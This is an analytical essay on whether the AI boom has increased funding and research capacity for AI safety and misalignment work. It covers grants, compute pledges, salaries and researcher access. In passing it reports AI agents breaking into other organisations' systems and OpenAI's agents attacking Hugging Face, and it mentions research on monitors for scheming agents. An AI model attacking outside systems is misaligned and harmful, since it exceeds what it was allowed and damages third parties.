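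The AI boom has alarmed donors, which has already led to more grants. It has also made some of them rich, which is a more direct form of crowding in, but much of that money has yet to arrive. Meanwhile, the companies are growing faster than their critics' budgets. Coefficient Giving's spending will have roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, while Anthropic's computing costs for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold in a year.

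### Three recent commitments

The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The fund began with just over £15 million in July 2025, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the backers, which include public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

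OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas people can pursue outside frontier companies. OpenAI could hardly have afforded the contribution without investors and customers, so the boom probably caused this part of the fund. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the money would otherwise have gone to its own safety researchers.

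AI companies have a reason to pool their spending on safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that they do too little of it because the initial costs are high and rivals can use the results. Trout works for a firm in the AI insurance business and favours insurance as part of the remedy, but the argument about shared benefits is standard in economics. A joint fund spreads the cost, though the sums are small so far. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, runs the AI Safety Fund, which has a little over $10 million in all. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of just over $5 million for 11 groups, one of which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents.

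Coefficient Giving's largest-ever AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will get $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. It hopes to combine theory and experiments to produce stronger evidence, before anyone trains a very capable system, that the system will be safe. Resolution argues that this is a good time to try because AI models can now do some of the theoretical work. The AI boom therefore helped both by persuading Coefficient Giving to act quickly and by supplying tools for the research.

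The grant adds less new research than its size suggests, at least at first. Resolution drew its founding staff from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small safety non-profit. They were already studying alignment, and their former employers have to replace them. The gain will come from people Resolution recruits from other fields and from any extra work its founders can do with more money and computing power.

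CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that Nvidia will give British researchers $50 million a year for five years, all of it as computing. Nvidia's profits come from the AI boom, so this is a clear case of mainstream funding reaching safety research. The pledge may also help Nvidia's sales, since researchers who learn to use its chips may later buy more of them. It came in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so alarm probably also played a part.

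Some of this computing may not go to research on the worst outcomes. NVIDIA says all of it will support research on the safety and security of AI agents, and most will go to the wider British safety community. But the company also names three laboratories that will receive a share. One is developing AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people, another is exploring new open-source designs for AI, and the third works partly on robotics. Each could use the chips for useful safety research or for work that mainly makes AI more capable, and outsiders would need a list of projects to know which.

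### People, pay and access

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on its grants. Applicants may disagree, since the AI Safety Fund chose its 11 groups from more than 100 proposals. Both views can be right if experienced researchers are scarce and many of the other proposals are weak.

In that situation, some of the new money will go to higher pay rather than more research. According to Akcigit and colleagues, industry already paid about five times as much as universities at the top of the market in 2021. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits but can't match the shares frontier companies offer. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries and more computing. If its spending rises from $351 million to $1 billion and the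 cost of each researcher rises by half, it will fund about 1.9 times as much work, compared with 2.8 times if the cost stays the same.

Success at a conference can lead researchers to leave universities. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that it raises their chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If that applied to one author of each safety paper in 2026, roughly 20 to 60 more of them would move. Some would continue their safety research there, as Leike did at Anthropic, but they would probably publish less of it. Coefficient Giving is trying to move people in the other direction with Project Tailwind, which looks for people, especially in frontier companies, who might start safety organisations.

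Outsiders can do a good deal with ordinary customer access. Wang and her co-authors, who describe themselves as independent researchers, tested up to 22 models over the internet. They warn that the tests may not be exactly repeatable, because users can't always control which version of a model they get. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate the computing power used in training for only 21 of their 26 chat models.

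Studying how a model acquires its aims is much harder, because that means training one. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. Even Nvidia's $50 million a year is about 7 per cent of what Anthropic seems to spend on computing for safety research. If some dangers appear only in the largest models, outsiders will need the companies' help to study them.

Outside researchers can get access they would otherwise lack by working with a company's staff. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42, which suggests that its researchers often help with projects run elsewhere. Such collaboration may, however, steer outsiders towards questions that the company is happy to see answered. Public pressure can also lead companies to grant access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit,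 helped to conduct an independent investigation.

### Catastrophic misalignment

Outside research on catastrophic misalignment has almost certainly increased. There were almost no conference papers on scheming and deception in the early years of the classification. Redwood, which studies how to prevent harm from models that may have bad aims, received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy from 2021 to 2023, or $8.5 million a year. Coefficient Giving's staff have now recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, about four times as much per year. Even if the cost of its research doubled, Redwood could still do about twice as much.

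Work on misalignment has grown as a fraction of all AI research, though that fraction is still very small. As a fraction of safety research, it has probably fallen since the early 2010s, when the field was a handful of people focused almost entirely on misalignment. Many of the newcomers study jailbreaks, safeguards and the inner workings of models, and some of that work may also prove relevant to misalignment. The falling share is therefore weak evidence that other safety research has displaced it, particularly as most of the newcomers never worked on misalignment.

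It is harder to say what would have happened without the boom. Most of today's experiments depend on systems that the boom paid for, and no language model in 2019 was capable enough for researchers to catch it scheming. Without the boom, though, more people might have continued with agent foundations, and they would have had longer to work before anyone built a dangerous system. On balance, the boom has probably crowded in research on misalignment, but the evidence is weaker than for safety research as a whole. It consists of a few dozen conference papers and some very large grants from one foundation.

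Relying so heavily on one donor is risky. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, gave $18.7 million to AI safety in about six months. The business behind the fund collapsed that November, and some of the fund's grantees had to return money.
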